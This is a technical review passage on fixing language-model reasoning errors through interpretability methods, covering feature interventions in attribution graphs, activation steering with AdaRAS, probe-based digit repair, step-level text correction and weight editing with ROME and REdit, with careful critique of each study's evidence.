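CRV flagged the second step. One of the measurements that most affected the classifier's output was the unusually high activation of a feature in a late layer. In the graph, Zhao and colleagues identified it as feature 91814 in the last layer, a feature they associate with multiplication. They suspected that it had become active too early, so they reran the solution up to the same point and set the feature to zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 as its second step, followed by 7 * 21 = 147.

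It matters that the feature is in the last layer. After that layer, the model only converts the residual stream into token scores, so the feature cannot affect any further calculation except through the token the model writes next. Leaving out some rescaling, setting the feature to zero changes the list of scores $s$ to

$$s' = s - a\, d\, W_U$$

where $a$ is the feature's activation, $d$ the pattern it adds to the residual stream, and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. The repair therefore amounts to lowering the scores of some tokens and raising others. The faulty step starts with "Multiply" and the corrected one with "Add", so lowering the score of "Multiply" may have been all that it took. Forbidding that word at the start of the step would test this, and would need no transcoders.

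Some evidence suggests that changing one token is often enough to correct a solution. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 91 failures by a small Qwen model on MATH, a set of competition problems. In 41 percent of them, they could identify a single token whose replacement corrected the solution. They used these pairs of wrong and replacement tokens to trace why the model had preferred the wrong one, and did not try to repair the model.

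Tracing the difference between two tokens would also suit the multiplication error. An ordinary attribution graph includes everything that made "Multiply" likely, such as the start of a new step, and much of this would make "Add" likely too. Tan and colleagues trace only what favours the wrong token over the right one, which removes the factors they share. They found the results informative for some failures but not for others.

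Even if feature 91814 was decisive in producing "Multiply", something in the earlier layers must have activated it, and Zhao and colleagues do not report what. The underlying fault might be that the model parsed the brackets incorrectly. It could then make the same error in a longer expression, where suppressing this feature would not help.

It is also unclear how long the feature stayed at zero. The corrected solution goes on to multiply 7 by 21, and its third step begins with "Multiply". If the feature was still at zero, the model could evidently multiply without it. If the feature had been switched back on by then, the repair depended on someone knowing when multiplication was the right operation.

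A useful control would be the expression ((7*(5+9))+7). It has the same numbers in the same order, but the model should multiply 7 by 14 and then add 7, so 105 is correct. If setting the feature to zero made the model add first here too, the repair would simply discourage multiplication. If the model still multiplied first, that would suggest the feature's effect depends on the brackets.

### Turning multiplication up

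In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues describe a second repair that works in the opposite direction. The expression (-(5+(4*9))) equals −41. The model correctly calculated 4 × 9 = 36 and 5 + 36 = 41, but then treated the leading minus sign as a subtraction from −1 and answered −42.

CRV flagged the last step, and analysis of its measurements suggested that a strong multiplication signal was missing. Zhao and colleagues reasoned that the model had failed to treat the minus sign as multiplication by −1. They increased the activation of a multiplication feature just before the faulty step, and the model wrote that −1 times 41 is −41. They do not identify the feature or say how much they increased its activation.

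The researchers suppressed multiplication in the first case and encouraged it in the second, so no fixed setting would have corrected both errors. Someone had to read each solution, identify the kind of mistake, and choose which feature to adjust and in which direction. CRV helped narrow the choice, but its classifier uses only summary numbers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect whether a particular feature, such as one for addition, is active when it should be. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a preliminary study of how to pick the right feature from a short list, in which the researchers describe the problem as far from solved.

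### How far two examples go

These two corrections are the only evidence for repair. Zhao and colleagues call this part of the work exploratory and a proof of concept, "not a general-purpose solution". They do not say how many errors or features they tried before these two succeeded. They also report no attempts on questions the model already answered correctly, so the rate at which the method disrupts correct answers is unknown.

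Both expressions contain only three operations. The original model solves 94.8 percent of such problems, which suggests that it is capable of solving them and that some of its rare failures are marginal, so other small changes might also have corrected them. Zhao and colleagues do not report setting other features of similar strength to zero, so we cannot tell whether the correction depended on the multiplication feature in particular.

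A labeled feature may also have no effect on the model's output. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoder features related to addition in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. Subtracting one group's contribution from the MLP layer's output lowered the model's accuracy on addition to 75.2 percent, and subtracting twice as much lowered it to 43.7 percent. Subtracting even four times another group's contribution had no noticeable effect. According to the paper, this second group is probably a by-product of incomplete transcoder training. Feature 91814 did have an effect in one test of this kind, on a single problem.

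Zhao and colleagues did all of their analysis, including the repairs, on the version of the model with transcoders in place of MLP layers. This version only approximates the original, and they give no accuracy figures for it on the three tasks. They could have carried the repair over to the original model by subtracting the feature's contribution from the real MLP layer's output, as in the addition experiment, but they do not report doing so.

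The amount of computation CRV requires is another obstacle. Zhao and colleagues trained the transcoders on 10 billion tokens of text, using 32 high-end processors. CRV then needs a new attribution graph for every step of every solution. They estimate that it takes orders of magnitude more computation than methods that read the output or the activations directly, and they present it as a research tool rather than a checker for everyday use.

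In both of the paper's examples, researchers studied the graph and chose a correction after the model had made the mistake. The paper includes no method for making this choice automatically. Press coverage made the work sound closer to a product. VentureBeat, a technology news site, called the interventions a "key breakthrough" that could correct faulty reasoning "on the fly", although it also described the work as a proof of concept. Open Source For You's *Meta Opens The LLM Black Box With Open Source Reasoning Verification Tech* reported that the method could "intervene in real time" to fix reasoning.

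Zhao and colleagues changed one feature at a time and showed that it influenced one answer. This doesn't establish that error patterns are causal, although VentureBeat described that as the most significant finding and the researchers make a similar claim. The classifier relies on measurements of the whole graph, such as the number of active features and their average strength. The researchers did not test whether changing such measurements, for example by making the graph denser, would make an error less likely.

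### Repairs tested on more errors

Nobody appears to have published a larger test of repairs chosen from attribution graphs. Several groups have since tried other ways of correcting mathematical errors on many more problems, and their results give some idea of what such a test might show.

The closest parallel is the work on sign errors in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*. The paper identifies a direction in the residual stream of each of five models that pushes the model towards writing a minus sign, and subtracts it at a few late layers. On problems not used to find the direction, this reversed between 4 and 93 percent of the wrongly written minus signs, depending on the model and problem type. A random direction of equal size changed only 1 of 923 cases, so the effect was specific to the identified direction.

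But on calculus problems in Llama 3.3 70B, the same change reversed all 24 correct minus signs as well as 21 of the 26 wrong ones. The direction represented "minus" and carried no information about whether a minus was correct. A multiplication feature could easily behave the same way, so that changing it would fix an expression where the model multiplies too early but break one where it multiplies at the right time. Zhao and colleagues could not have noticed this because they had only two examples, both errors.

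Liu, Yu and colleagues (*RESCUE*, 2026) did test whether fixing wrong answers spoiled right ones, using the same Llama model as Zhao and colleagues and a Qwen model of similar size. They searched for small parts of the MLP layers whose removal corrected wrong answers while leaving right ones alone, refining the search with several generated solutions per problem. They then trained only the weights in those parts, about 1.4 percent of the candidates, on corrected solutions. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 80 to 91 percent. Across their repairs, average performance on eight unrelated benchmarks stayed at 99.4 percent of its original level.

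Ordinary fine-tuning came within 3 points of RESCUE on GSM8K. Most of the 11-point gain therefore seems to come from training on corrected solutions, and a smaller part from choosing where to train. RESCUE also lacks much of what made CRV attractive, because it finds the parts to change by automatic search, without revealing what any of them do.

A study of long addition has both an explanation of the errors and a repair tested at scale. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3 4B 10,000 problems that each required adding three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so at each digit it has to estimate what the columns further right will carry over. In a short example, 123 + 392 + 136, the digits in the hundreds column add up to 5, those in the tens column to 14 and those in the units column to 11. The columns to the right of the hundreds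 contribute

$$\Phi = \frac{14}{10} + \frac{11}{100} = 1.51$$

Rounding this down gives a carry of 1, so the first digit of the answer is 5 + 1 = 6. Wen and colleagues found that the model's activations reflect the value of $\Phi$, not just the whole number carried. Errors were most common when $\Phi$ was close to a whole number. If the true value is 0.98, for example, a small inaccuracy can turn a carry of 0 into a carry of 1, making the digit one too high.

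To repair the errors, they trained one probe to read the column's sum from the last layer and another to read $\Phi$. When the model's digit did not match these readings, they replaced it with the one that did. If the reading of $\Phi$ was within 0.1 of a whole number, they allowed either carry. The repair corrected 30.5 percent of the wrong digits and made 1.9 percent of the right ones wrong. They report that the share of correct digits rose from 86.3 to 89.6 percent, but the rates of corrected and newly wrong digits imply a slightly smaller gain of about 2.6 points.

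Without the margin, the repair corrected 44.4 percent of the wrong digits but made 5.9 percent of the right ones wrong, and overall accuracy reached only 87.3 percent. The gentler repair, with the margin, did better because right digits were about six times as common as wrong ones.

Wen and colleagues also checked which of the two readings was wrong when the repair failed. In a version without the margin, supplying the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0 percent, while supplying the true column sum raised it to 90.5 percent. This supports their explanation that the model adds each column well and mostly makes mistakes in estimating the carry.

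Unlike the two CRV repairs, this one is triggered automatically, without anyone inspecting the solution. However, it leaves the model's faulty estimate in place and overwrites the digit afterwards. It also relies on a known rule for calculating the right digit from the two readings, which exists for addition but not for choosing the next step in a word problem.

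## Steering mathematics and coding attempts that look wrong

Competition mathematics and programming have no rule like the one for carrying digits, so a repair has to make the model more likely to find the right steps itself. In *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to do this with Adaptive Reasoning Activation Steering (AdaRAS), which adjusts 50 neurons in the MLP layers, and only on problems the model seems likely to get wrong.

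### Neurons that differ between right and wrong attempts

AdaRAS starts from about 15 problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't:

1. Sample many attempts at each problem, and pair right attempts with wrong ones, four pairs per problem.
2. Average each neuron's activation over all the tokens of each attempt.
3. Subtract the neuron's average in the wrong attempts from its average in the right ones.
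4. Keep only neurons whose average is positive in one group and negative in the other, and choose the 50 with the largest differences.

While the model writes a solution, AdaRAS adds a fraction $\alpha$ of each neuron's difference to that neuron's activation at every token. If a neuron's activation averages 0.4 in right attempts and −0.2 in wrong ones, the difference is 0.6, so with $\alpha$ = 0.3 AdaRAS adds 0.18.

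Each pair comes from the same problem, so topic and difficulty can't explain the differences, but other things that accompany failure could, such as the model repeating itself. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had already used activation differences to find and steer reasoning neurons in *Enhancing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Neuron Activation Differential Analysis*, with gains that Dong and colleagues describe as limited. AdaRAS adds the sign test in step 4 and a gate that controls when to steer.

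The gate is a small classifier that predicts whether the unsteered model will fail. Its input is 256 selected activations, taken while the model processes the problem and before it writes anything. The gate therefore cannot detect an error made partway through a solution. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high school students, its AUROC was 0.83.

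Dong and colleagues say that AdaRAS needs no additional training. This is true of the language model's weights, but the gate must be trained on examples labelled by whether the model solved them. They used 828 examples from AIME, 1,000 from MATH, 1,700 from GSM8K and 163 from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Training the gate therefore requires an answer key or working tests for a few hundred similar problems.

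### Gains on ten benchmarks

The main tests used Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ contain the same problems as HumanEval and MBPP, with stricter tests.

| Benchmark | Test problems | Before | After | Net gain in problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23 | 47.8% | 60.9% | 3 |
| AIME 2025 | 22 | 40.9% | 54.5% | 3 |
| AIME, other years | 150 | 47.3% | 52.7% | 8 |
| AMC 12 | 91 | 65.9% | 70.3% | 4 |
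| MATH-500 | 500 | 84.8% | 86.4% | 8 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 88.3% | 89.1% | 10 |
| HumanEval | 149 | 77.2% | 79.2% | 3 |
| HumanEval+ | 149 | 69.8% | 73.2% | 5 |
| MBPP | 378 | 68.8% | 72.2% | 13 |
| MBPP+ | 378 | 58.2% | 60.6% | 9 |

Every score rose, but the two largest gains, of 13 to 14 points, each came from three more correct answers. Small changes to the prompt had effects of similar size. When Dong and colleagues removed the phrase "Let's think step by step", the unsteered model's correct answers fell from 11 to 7 on AIME 2024 and rose from 9 to 11 on AIME 2025. Without the phrase, steering still added three correct answers on AIME 2024 but none on AIME 2025.

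The choice of neurons seems to matter. Steering randomly chosen neurons reduced the number of correct answers from 11 to 8 in 2024 and from 9 to 6 in 2025.

A more serious doubt concerns greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. All the results in the table use it. For a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model trained for long reasoning, Dong and colleagues also tried the official sampling settings, which pick tokens with some randomness, and averaged four runs:

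| | AIME 2024, unsteered | AIME 2024, steered | AIME 2025, unsteered | AIME 2025, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 56.5% | 65.2% | 63.6% | 77.3% |
| Official sampling | 60.9% | 62.0% | 75.0% | 76.1% |

With sampling, steering added only about one point, which is within the variation between runs. Sampling alone gave half of the gain that steering gave under greedy decoding in 2024, and most of it in 2025. Much of what AdaRAS repairs in this model may therefore be a weakness of greedy decoding, which can leave a model repeating itself, rather than faulty reasoning.

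Results on other model sizes are mixed. An ordinary Qwen3 4B improved on all ten benchmarks and solved 12 more of the 150 problems from other AIME years. Qwen3 14B solved one more problem on AIME 2025 and no more on AIME 2024.

On the seven other benchmarks, including programming, neurons chosen on AIME matched the neurons chosen for each benchmark or beat them by up to 1.4 points. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that different tasks share reasoning mechanisms. The same result could occur if the change makes the model's writing steadier without involving any particular skill.

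In the paper's three worked examples, steering with AdaRAS corrected three different errors. In the first, the model had to multiply $\log_k(k+1)$ for every $k$ from 4 to 63. The product is $\log_4 64 = 3$, but the unsteered model gave the reciprocal, 1/3. In another, it overlooked a geometric constraint, and in the third it simplified an equation wrongly. Since AdaRAS adds the same set of numbers on every problem, those numbers can't contain a separate correction for each error. They must shift something more general, which nobody has identified.

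### When to steer only some problems

Steering every AIME problem gave 13 right answers in 2024 and 10 in 2025, compared with 14 and 12 when the gate chose which problems to steer. Dong and colleagues don't report how many answers steering corrected or spoiled, but these totals set lower limits. Greedy decoding always gives the same output, so each answer with the gate matches either the unsteered or the fully steered one, assuming the same steering strength. The gate could therefore beat full steering only where it left a problem unsteered and steering would have spoiled a right answer. This happened at least once in 2024 and twice in 2025, so full steering spoiled at least 3 of the 20 right answers. Because the total still rose from 20 to 23, it must also have corrected at least 6 of the 25 wrong ones.

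The value of a gate depends on two more rates. Its hit rate $h$ is the share of failures it flags, and its false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of right answers it flags by mistake. With $W$ wrong answers, $R$ right ones, correction rate $c$ and disruption rate $d$, the net gains are

$$\text{steer everything: } Wc - Rd, \qquad \text{steer flagged problems: } hWc - fRd$$

An AUROC of 0.83 is compatible with a hit rate of about 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of about 30 percent. The table applies these rates to 1,000 hypothetical problems, assuming that steering corrects 20 percent of wrong answers.

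| Right before steering | Disruption rate | Steer everything | Steer flagged problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | +50 | +65 |
| 500 | 4% | +80 | +74 |
| 900 | 10% | −70 | −11 |
| 900 | 4% | −16 | +5 |

In the second row, the gate misses more corrections than it prevents disruptions, so steering everything is better. In the third, the gate prevents most of the damage, but leaving the model alone would be better still. Selective steering beats both alternatives when

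$$\frac{W}{R}\cdot\frac{1-h}{1-f} \;<\; \frac{d}{c} \;<\; \frac{W}{R}\cdot\frac{h}{f}$$

This means a disruption rate between about 6 and 53 percent for the model that starts at 50 percent accuracy, but only 0.6 to 6 percent for the one that starts at 90 percent. The calculation assumes that steering works equally well on flagged and unflagged failures. A gate that mostly flags problems steering cannot fix would do worse.

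If the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate, the two limits are equal and the gate cannot beat both alternatives. Skipping problems at random is therefore a good control. *VERS* (2026), which steers a reasoning model to reduce needless self-doubt, includes such a control. Accuracy was 86.75 percent when a probe paused the steering where a useful check seemed about to start, and 87.75 percent when the pauses were random, so the probe had no apparent benefit. Dong and colleagues also added their gate to a different method of choosing neurons, and scores rose on six benchmarks and fell on four.

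Gating helped much more in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), where the goal was to make a model state that some problems have no solution. Steering at every token made the model abandon many problems it could solve, but steering only at tokens where a probe's score passed a threshold greatly reduced this.

Accurate probes do not guarantee effective steering, as Nwadike and colleagues found on number puzzles. Their probes reached an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of a solution, but their best steering attempts on 256 problems each corrected five answers and spoiled three or four. One of those attempts used a direction optimised specifically to make right answers more likely.

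### A direction between reasoning and recall

AdaRAS compares successful and failed attempts. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead compares questions that need reasoning, such as (5 + 2) × 3, with questions that need recall, such as the capital of the United States. It averages the residual stream at the last token for each kind of question, then subtracts the recall average from the reasoning average. Adding the resulting direction should push a model towards reasoning, and subtracting it should push the model towards recall.

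They tested four base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. They tuned the steering strength on separate validation questions, then added the direction on reasoning benchmarks and subtracted it on recall benchmarks. MMLU-Pro is a broad set of exam questions, and they used GPT-4o to classify which ones needed reasoning. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, recall | PopQA | C-Eval humanities | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MGSM |
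|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 9.3 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 15.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.8 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5.6 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The median gain is 2.2 points, and most of the large gains are on MMLU-Pro. The main results don't include a comparison with a random direction of equal length, so they don't show how much of the effect depends on this particular direction.

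Hong and colleagues also collected 184 questions that Llama 3 got wrong and whose activations lay on the "wrong" side, such as a recall question with activations typical of reasoning. One asked how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times higher. The model tried to reason and answered that the wave travels at a quarter of the speed. After they shifted its activations towards recall, it correctly answered that the speed doesn't change. Accuracy on the 184 questions rose from 0 to 21 percent, or about 39 corrections. Since they chose only questions the model had got wrong, accuracy had to start at zero and could not fall.

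Hong and colleagues' direction may not represent reasoning itself. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports a similar direction in a small Qwen3 model that separated 400 reasoning and recall questions almost perfectly. But a classifier given only the questions' words was right 96 percent of the time, so the direction could partly reflect vocabulary. Hong and colleagues' direction did separate the two kinds of question in several languages and subjects, which is some evidence that it represents more than vocabulary.

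Nabi also compared the model with a version trained further with reinforcement learning. A direction in the new version still separated the questions almost perfectly, but its average cosine similarity to the old direction was only 0.45, where 1 would mean no change. Anyone who relies on such a direction might have to find it again after each round of training.

### Correcting the written solution

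A simpler repair, which needs no access to the model's activations, is to find the first bad step in a written solution, replace it and let the model continue. Li, Song and colleagues tested this in *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (November 2026) on two open models, Qwen3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They used graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond and harder, expert-written questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

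Li and colleagues gave the failed attempts, but not the reference answers, to GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model from OpenAI. It located 3,197 errors and wrote a minimal correction for each where it could. They discarded 698 corrections that revealed the final answer, along with a few unusable cases. For each of the remaining 2,478 errors, they cut the solution off just before the error and had the original model continue, once with the correction and once without.

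The unassisted restart controls for the chance that a model avoids the error on a second try. It gave 146 right answers, and the corrected version gave 240, a gain of 3.8 percentage points. The gain was 14.8 points on GPQA-Diamond but only 1.6 on HLE, where the models often made further mistakes.

A single attempt can contain several errors, so Li and colleagues also compared ways of choosing one to repair. One method turned each faulty step into a short standalone question, asked the model each question four times, and chose the step whose question the model got wrong most often. The results cover 326 failed attempts.

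| Step chosen | Right after unassisted restart | Right after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest error | 10.1% | 18.1% |
| Most often failed as a separate question | 6.7% | 15.3% |
| Random error | 6.2% | 11.3% |

Repairing the earliest error worked best, although its lead over the second method could be due to chance. The lead seems to come from restarting before other mistakes have accumulated, since the corrections themselves added about 8 points with either method.

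The standalone questions also showed that most errors were slips. For 84 percent of errors, the model failed the corresponding question at most once in four tries. This is encouraging for internal steering because it suggests that the models usually have the ability they need.

Another OpenAI model checked 48 of the errors and confirmed 42 as real, but judged the corrections valid for only 33 of those. For Qwen on GPQA-Diamond, it approved 6 of 11 corrections.

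### What steering can add to text corrections

Nobody has run AdaRAS and text correction on the same failures, so their success rates can't be compared directly. Li and colleagues used an answer key to select failed attempts for text correction and told GPT-6 Astra that each one was wrong, while AdaRAS has to predict which problems will fail. AdaRAS's scores also account for correct answers it turns wrong. Li and colleagues did not test whether GPT-6 Astra would "correct" sound steps in successful solutions, so their method's disruption rate is unknown.

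Steering also takes much less computation than text correction. The gate takes about a tenth of a second per problem, and adjusting 50 neurons adds little. Text correction requires a second model to read the whole solution and the first model to then rewrite the rest. Anyone using GPT-6 Astra as the second model could instead ask it to solve the problem.

A text correction is specific and readable, so a person can check whether a replaced step is right, but they can't check whether adding 0.18 to a neuron is right for a particular problem. When the solution is written out, the main advantages of internal steering are therefore that it takes less computation and doesn't need a stronger model. Steering has a clearer advantage when there is no intermediate text to correct, as when a model chooses the wrong number of closing brackets in a single prediction.

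The two approaches can also work together. *NeuReasoner* (2026) uses small classifiers to detect failures from the activity of key neurons, then inserts special tokens that prompt the model to correct itself in writing. It reports gains of up to 27 percent across models with 8 to 70 billion weights, but the method requires first fine-tuning each model to respond to those tokens.

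## Changing a rule of logic in the weights

Unlike steering, a weight edit is lasting, so one correction could in principle fix every later problem that needs the same reasoning. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to edit rules of logic this way in *Reforming the Mechanism*. Their method, REdit, grew out of research on editing facts, where models often learn to repeat a new fact without using it to reason.

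### Editing a fact

ROME (rank-one model editing) is the best-known method for editing facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They ran the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", then ran it again with random noise added to the tokens for "Space Needle". They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one activation from the first run, to see which activations brought "Seattle" back.

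Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream only at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. MLP layers accounted for most of the effect at that token, so Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers retrieve facts about a subject. Researchers dispute whether this kind of tracing picks the best layer to edit.

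To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME changes one matrix $W$ in one of those MLP layers:

1. Record the input to $W$ at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over 50 short random openings. Call it $k_*$.
2. Search for an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" but barely changes how it completes "Space Needle is a".
3. Change $W$ so that the input $k_*$ produces the output $v_*$:

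$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the inputs that $W$ receives on ordinary text. For the input $k_*$, the added term equals $v_* - Wk_*$, so the new output is exactly $v_*$. The outputs for other inputs change as little as possible, as in CREME, which borrowed this calculation.

In tests on thousands of deliberately false facts, the edit made the false answer more probable than the true one almost every time, and 96.4 percent of the time when the question was reworded. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable in 75.4 percent of cases, down from 78.1 percent before editing. Meng and colleagues did not study logical knowledge.

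### New facts that models don't use

If an edit changes a model's stored British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, its answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with questions of two to four steps. After ROME edits, GPT-J recalled 88.3 percent of the new facts but correctly answered only 7.4 percent of the questions that depended on them. Before editing, it had correctly answered 40.5 percent of the same questions using the old facts. Letting the edited model write out its reasoning raised its score to 19.9 percent.

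In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested six kinds of consequence that should follow from an edit. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, then Prince should also become that man's brother. The editing methods averaged just 38 to 66 percent, even though the researchers counted only edits that had worked and questions the model could answer beforehand. Stating the new fact in the prompt, after "Imagine that", worked much better. On logical consequences for well-known subjects, a 7-billion-weight Llama model scored 57.2 percent with the prompt and 22.0 percent with ROME.

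Part of the problem is which layer is edited. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests ROME edits in different layers of GPT-J. When a two-step question needed the new fact for its first step, accuracy was 28.3 percent with an edit in layer 5 and 3.3 percent with one in layer 20. When the question needed the new fact for its second step, accuracy was 3.9 percent with the layer 5 edit and 10.0 percent with the layer 20 edit. This fits the account in *Hopping Too Late*, in which the model must look up the second fact after it has found the first.

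Writing the same fact into six layers raised average accuracy from 16.1 to 31.6 percent. All of the gain came from questions that needed the fact for their second step. But the new answer also spread to other subjects. For similar subjects, the true answer remained more likely than the new one in only 17.0 percent of cases, down from 76.3 percent with a single edit in layer 5. The model's writing also became repetitive.

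*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a more selective method, MCircKE, which traces the circuit for a multi-step question and trains small additions to the weights only in that circuit. In GPT-2 XL, accuracy on multi-step questions was 49.0 percent with MCircKE and 12.5 percent with ROME. In GPT-2 Large, training the traced circuits gave 67.7 percent, compared with 39.3 percent for training the whole model and 15.1 percent for training the same number of random connections. The random version usually failed to store even the fact itself, so its low score is weak evidence about reasoning in particular. Like CREME, MCircKE requires knowing in advance which chain of facts a question will use.

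### Edits in models that write out their reasoning

Many newer models write long reasoning before they answer, which gives an edit more chances to fail. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRANE*, studied this in models that take both images and text. They found three problems:

- **Broken format.** Vision-R1, a reasoning model, normally puts its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections. After ordinary fine-tuning or a low-rank edit (a small trained addition to the weights), none of its outputs had the right format.
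- **Reasoning against the new fact.** Shown a photo of the central library of Mexico's national university and told that it was Brasenose College, Oxford, the model recognised the library and rejected the new fact. With facts supplied in the prompt, its success rate was 57.2 percent when the photo was compatible with the fact and 10.8 percent when it was not.
- **Narrow recall.** GRACE, a method that stores edits in a separate lookup table, succeeded on 91.2 percent of the original questions but only 0.2 percent of reworded ones. This result comes from another model, Qwen2.5-VL.

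Common tests miss these failures because they feed the model the expected answer token by token and check each prediction, so the model never writes its own reasoning. The second failure is arguably good reasoning, since the new facts were false. But a true correction could fail the same way if the model's reasoning led it back to its old belief.

Two results are hard to reconcile. After low-rank edits, Vision-R1 produced no correctly formatted outputs, yet it scored 76.8 percent for reworded questions on a measure that requires the written reasoning to rely on the new fact. Perhaps the model still reasoned but stopped writing the markers around its reasoning.

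CRANE, Huang and colleagues' own method, looks up the relevant fact and adds it to the prompt instead of editing weights for each fact. It relies on a model trained once to use such facts. It succeeded in 96.9 percent of cases where the photo contradicted the fact. But on unrelated images, an irrelevant fact affected the model's reasoning or answer about a third of the time.

Text-only models have similar trouble. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) edited an 8-billion-weight DeepSeek reasoning model. A single ROME edit worked 36 percent of the time, and after a long series of edits the model recalled 1 percent of the new facts. Looking facts up and adding them to the prompt worked 85 to 90 percent of the time. Even when an edit produced the right next word, the model's written reasoning often returned to the old fact.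 The model's average accuracy in mathematics fell by 2.7 points after ten ROME edits and to almost zero after 100.

### What counts as a rule

Lei and colleagues edited rules of logic instead of facts. One such rule is modus tollens: if A implies B, and B is false, then A is false. For example, if rain always makes the street wet and the street is dry, it has not rained. The rule works whatever A and B stand for, so they define a reasoning pattern as a set of premises and a question written with placeholders. Two problems share a pattern if they differ only in what fills the placeholders.

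Their problems come from ContextHub, a logic dataset. In one, the premises are that if uplift or powerful erosion has shaped an area, it will have tall, steep mountains, and that a particular area has no such mountains. The model must decide whether powerful erosion has shaped that area, answering "True", "False", or "N/A" if the premises don't settle the question. The correct answer is "False". The same pattern appears in the dataset with nonsense words in place of the geology.

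The researchers edit the model on one problem, then measure two things:

- **Generality** is the edited model's accuracy on other problems with the same pattern.
- **Locality** is the share of its originally right answers on other patterns that stay right. Subtracting it from 100 percent gives the disruption rate on those patterns.

The paper's written definition of locality covers only answers that were originally right, but its formula omits this restriction. The reported scores make sense only with this restriction, since many are above 90 percent for a model that was originally right 45 to 61 percent of the time.

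Generality and locality conflict. Suppose a brain aneurysm always causes bleeding or swelling on a scan, and a scan shows no bleeding. The right answer to "Is there an aneurysm?" is "N/A", because the scan might still show swelling, even though the problem looks like modus tollens. A weak edit may teach the model only about wet streets, while a strong one may make it wrongly rule out the aneurysm. When Lei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on single problems, larger training steps raised generality and lowered locality.

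### Overlapping circuits

Lei and colleagues suspected that an edit spreads to other patterns when they share a circuit. To find each pattern's circuit, they took ten problems and made a second version of each that asked about the first statement in the premises, which they treat as a simple lookup. They then estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the right answer:

$$\text{effect}(e) \approx \nabla_{v_e} s \cdot \left(v_e^{\text{lookup}} - v_e^{\text{original}}\right)$$

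Here $v_e$ is the activation passing along connection $e$, and $s$ is the log-probability of the right answer to the original problem. The formula approximates activation patching without a separate run for each connection. They averaged the results over the ten problems and kept the 5 percent of connections that mattered most.

If $w_i(e)$ is the importance of a connection for pattern $i$, one measure of the distance between two circuits is

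$$d(i,j) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \min\{w_i(e), w_j(e)\}}{\sum_e \max\{w_i(e), w_j(e)\}}$$

This measure is 0 for identical circuits and 1 for circuits with nothing in common. Lei and colleagues also used an "edit distance", which divides the sum of the differences $|w_i(e)-w_j(e)|$ by the same denominator. Each difference is the larger weight minus the smaller, so the two measures are equal. A third measure accounts for where the connections are in the model.

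They then fine-tuned the model on one pattern at a time and measured how much its accuracy on every other pattern changed. The closer two patterns' circuits were, the more an edit to one pattern changed accuracy on the other. This held across random seeds, amounts of editing and data samples.

Lei and colleagues call this the Circuit-Interference Law and describe the effect as directly proportional to the overlap, but the evidence is a correlation. Two patterns with similar wording or logical form may share a circuit and respond alike to training without the shared circuit being the cause. Comparing pairs of patterns that are equally similar on the surface but differ in circuit overlap would help separate the two explanations. The measure of interference also ignores direction, so a change from 60 to 65 percent counts the same as one from 60 to 55, and some of the "interference" may be improvement.

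### Reshaping the circuits, then editing

REdit tries to change the overlap before making any edit. It treats the importance of all the connections as one long list of numbers, scaled to length 1, and trains the model so that lists from the same pattern become more alike and lists from different patterns less alike. For a list $u$, another list $u^+$ from the same pattern, and lists $u_j$ from other patterns, the training reduces

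$$L = -\log \frac{e^{u \cdot u^+}}{e^{u \cdot u^+} + \sum_j e^{u \cdot u_j}}$$

With one other pattern, similarities of 0.6 within the pattern and 0.5 across patterns give a loss of 0.64. If training changes them to 0.9 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.37.

Each round of reshaping has three steps:

1. Make two temporary copies of the model and train each for five small steps on a different comparison of patterns.
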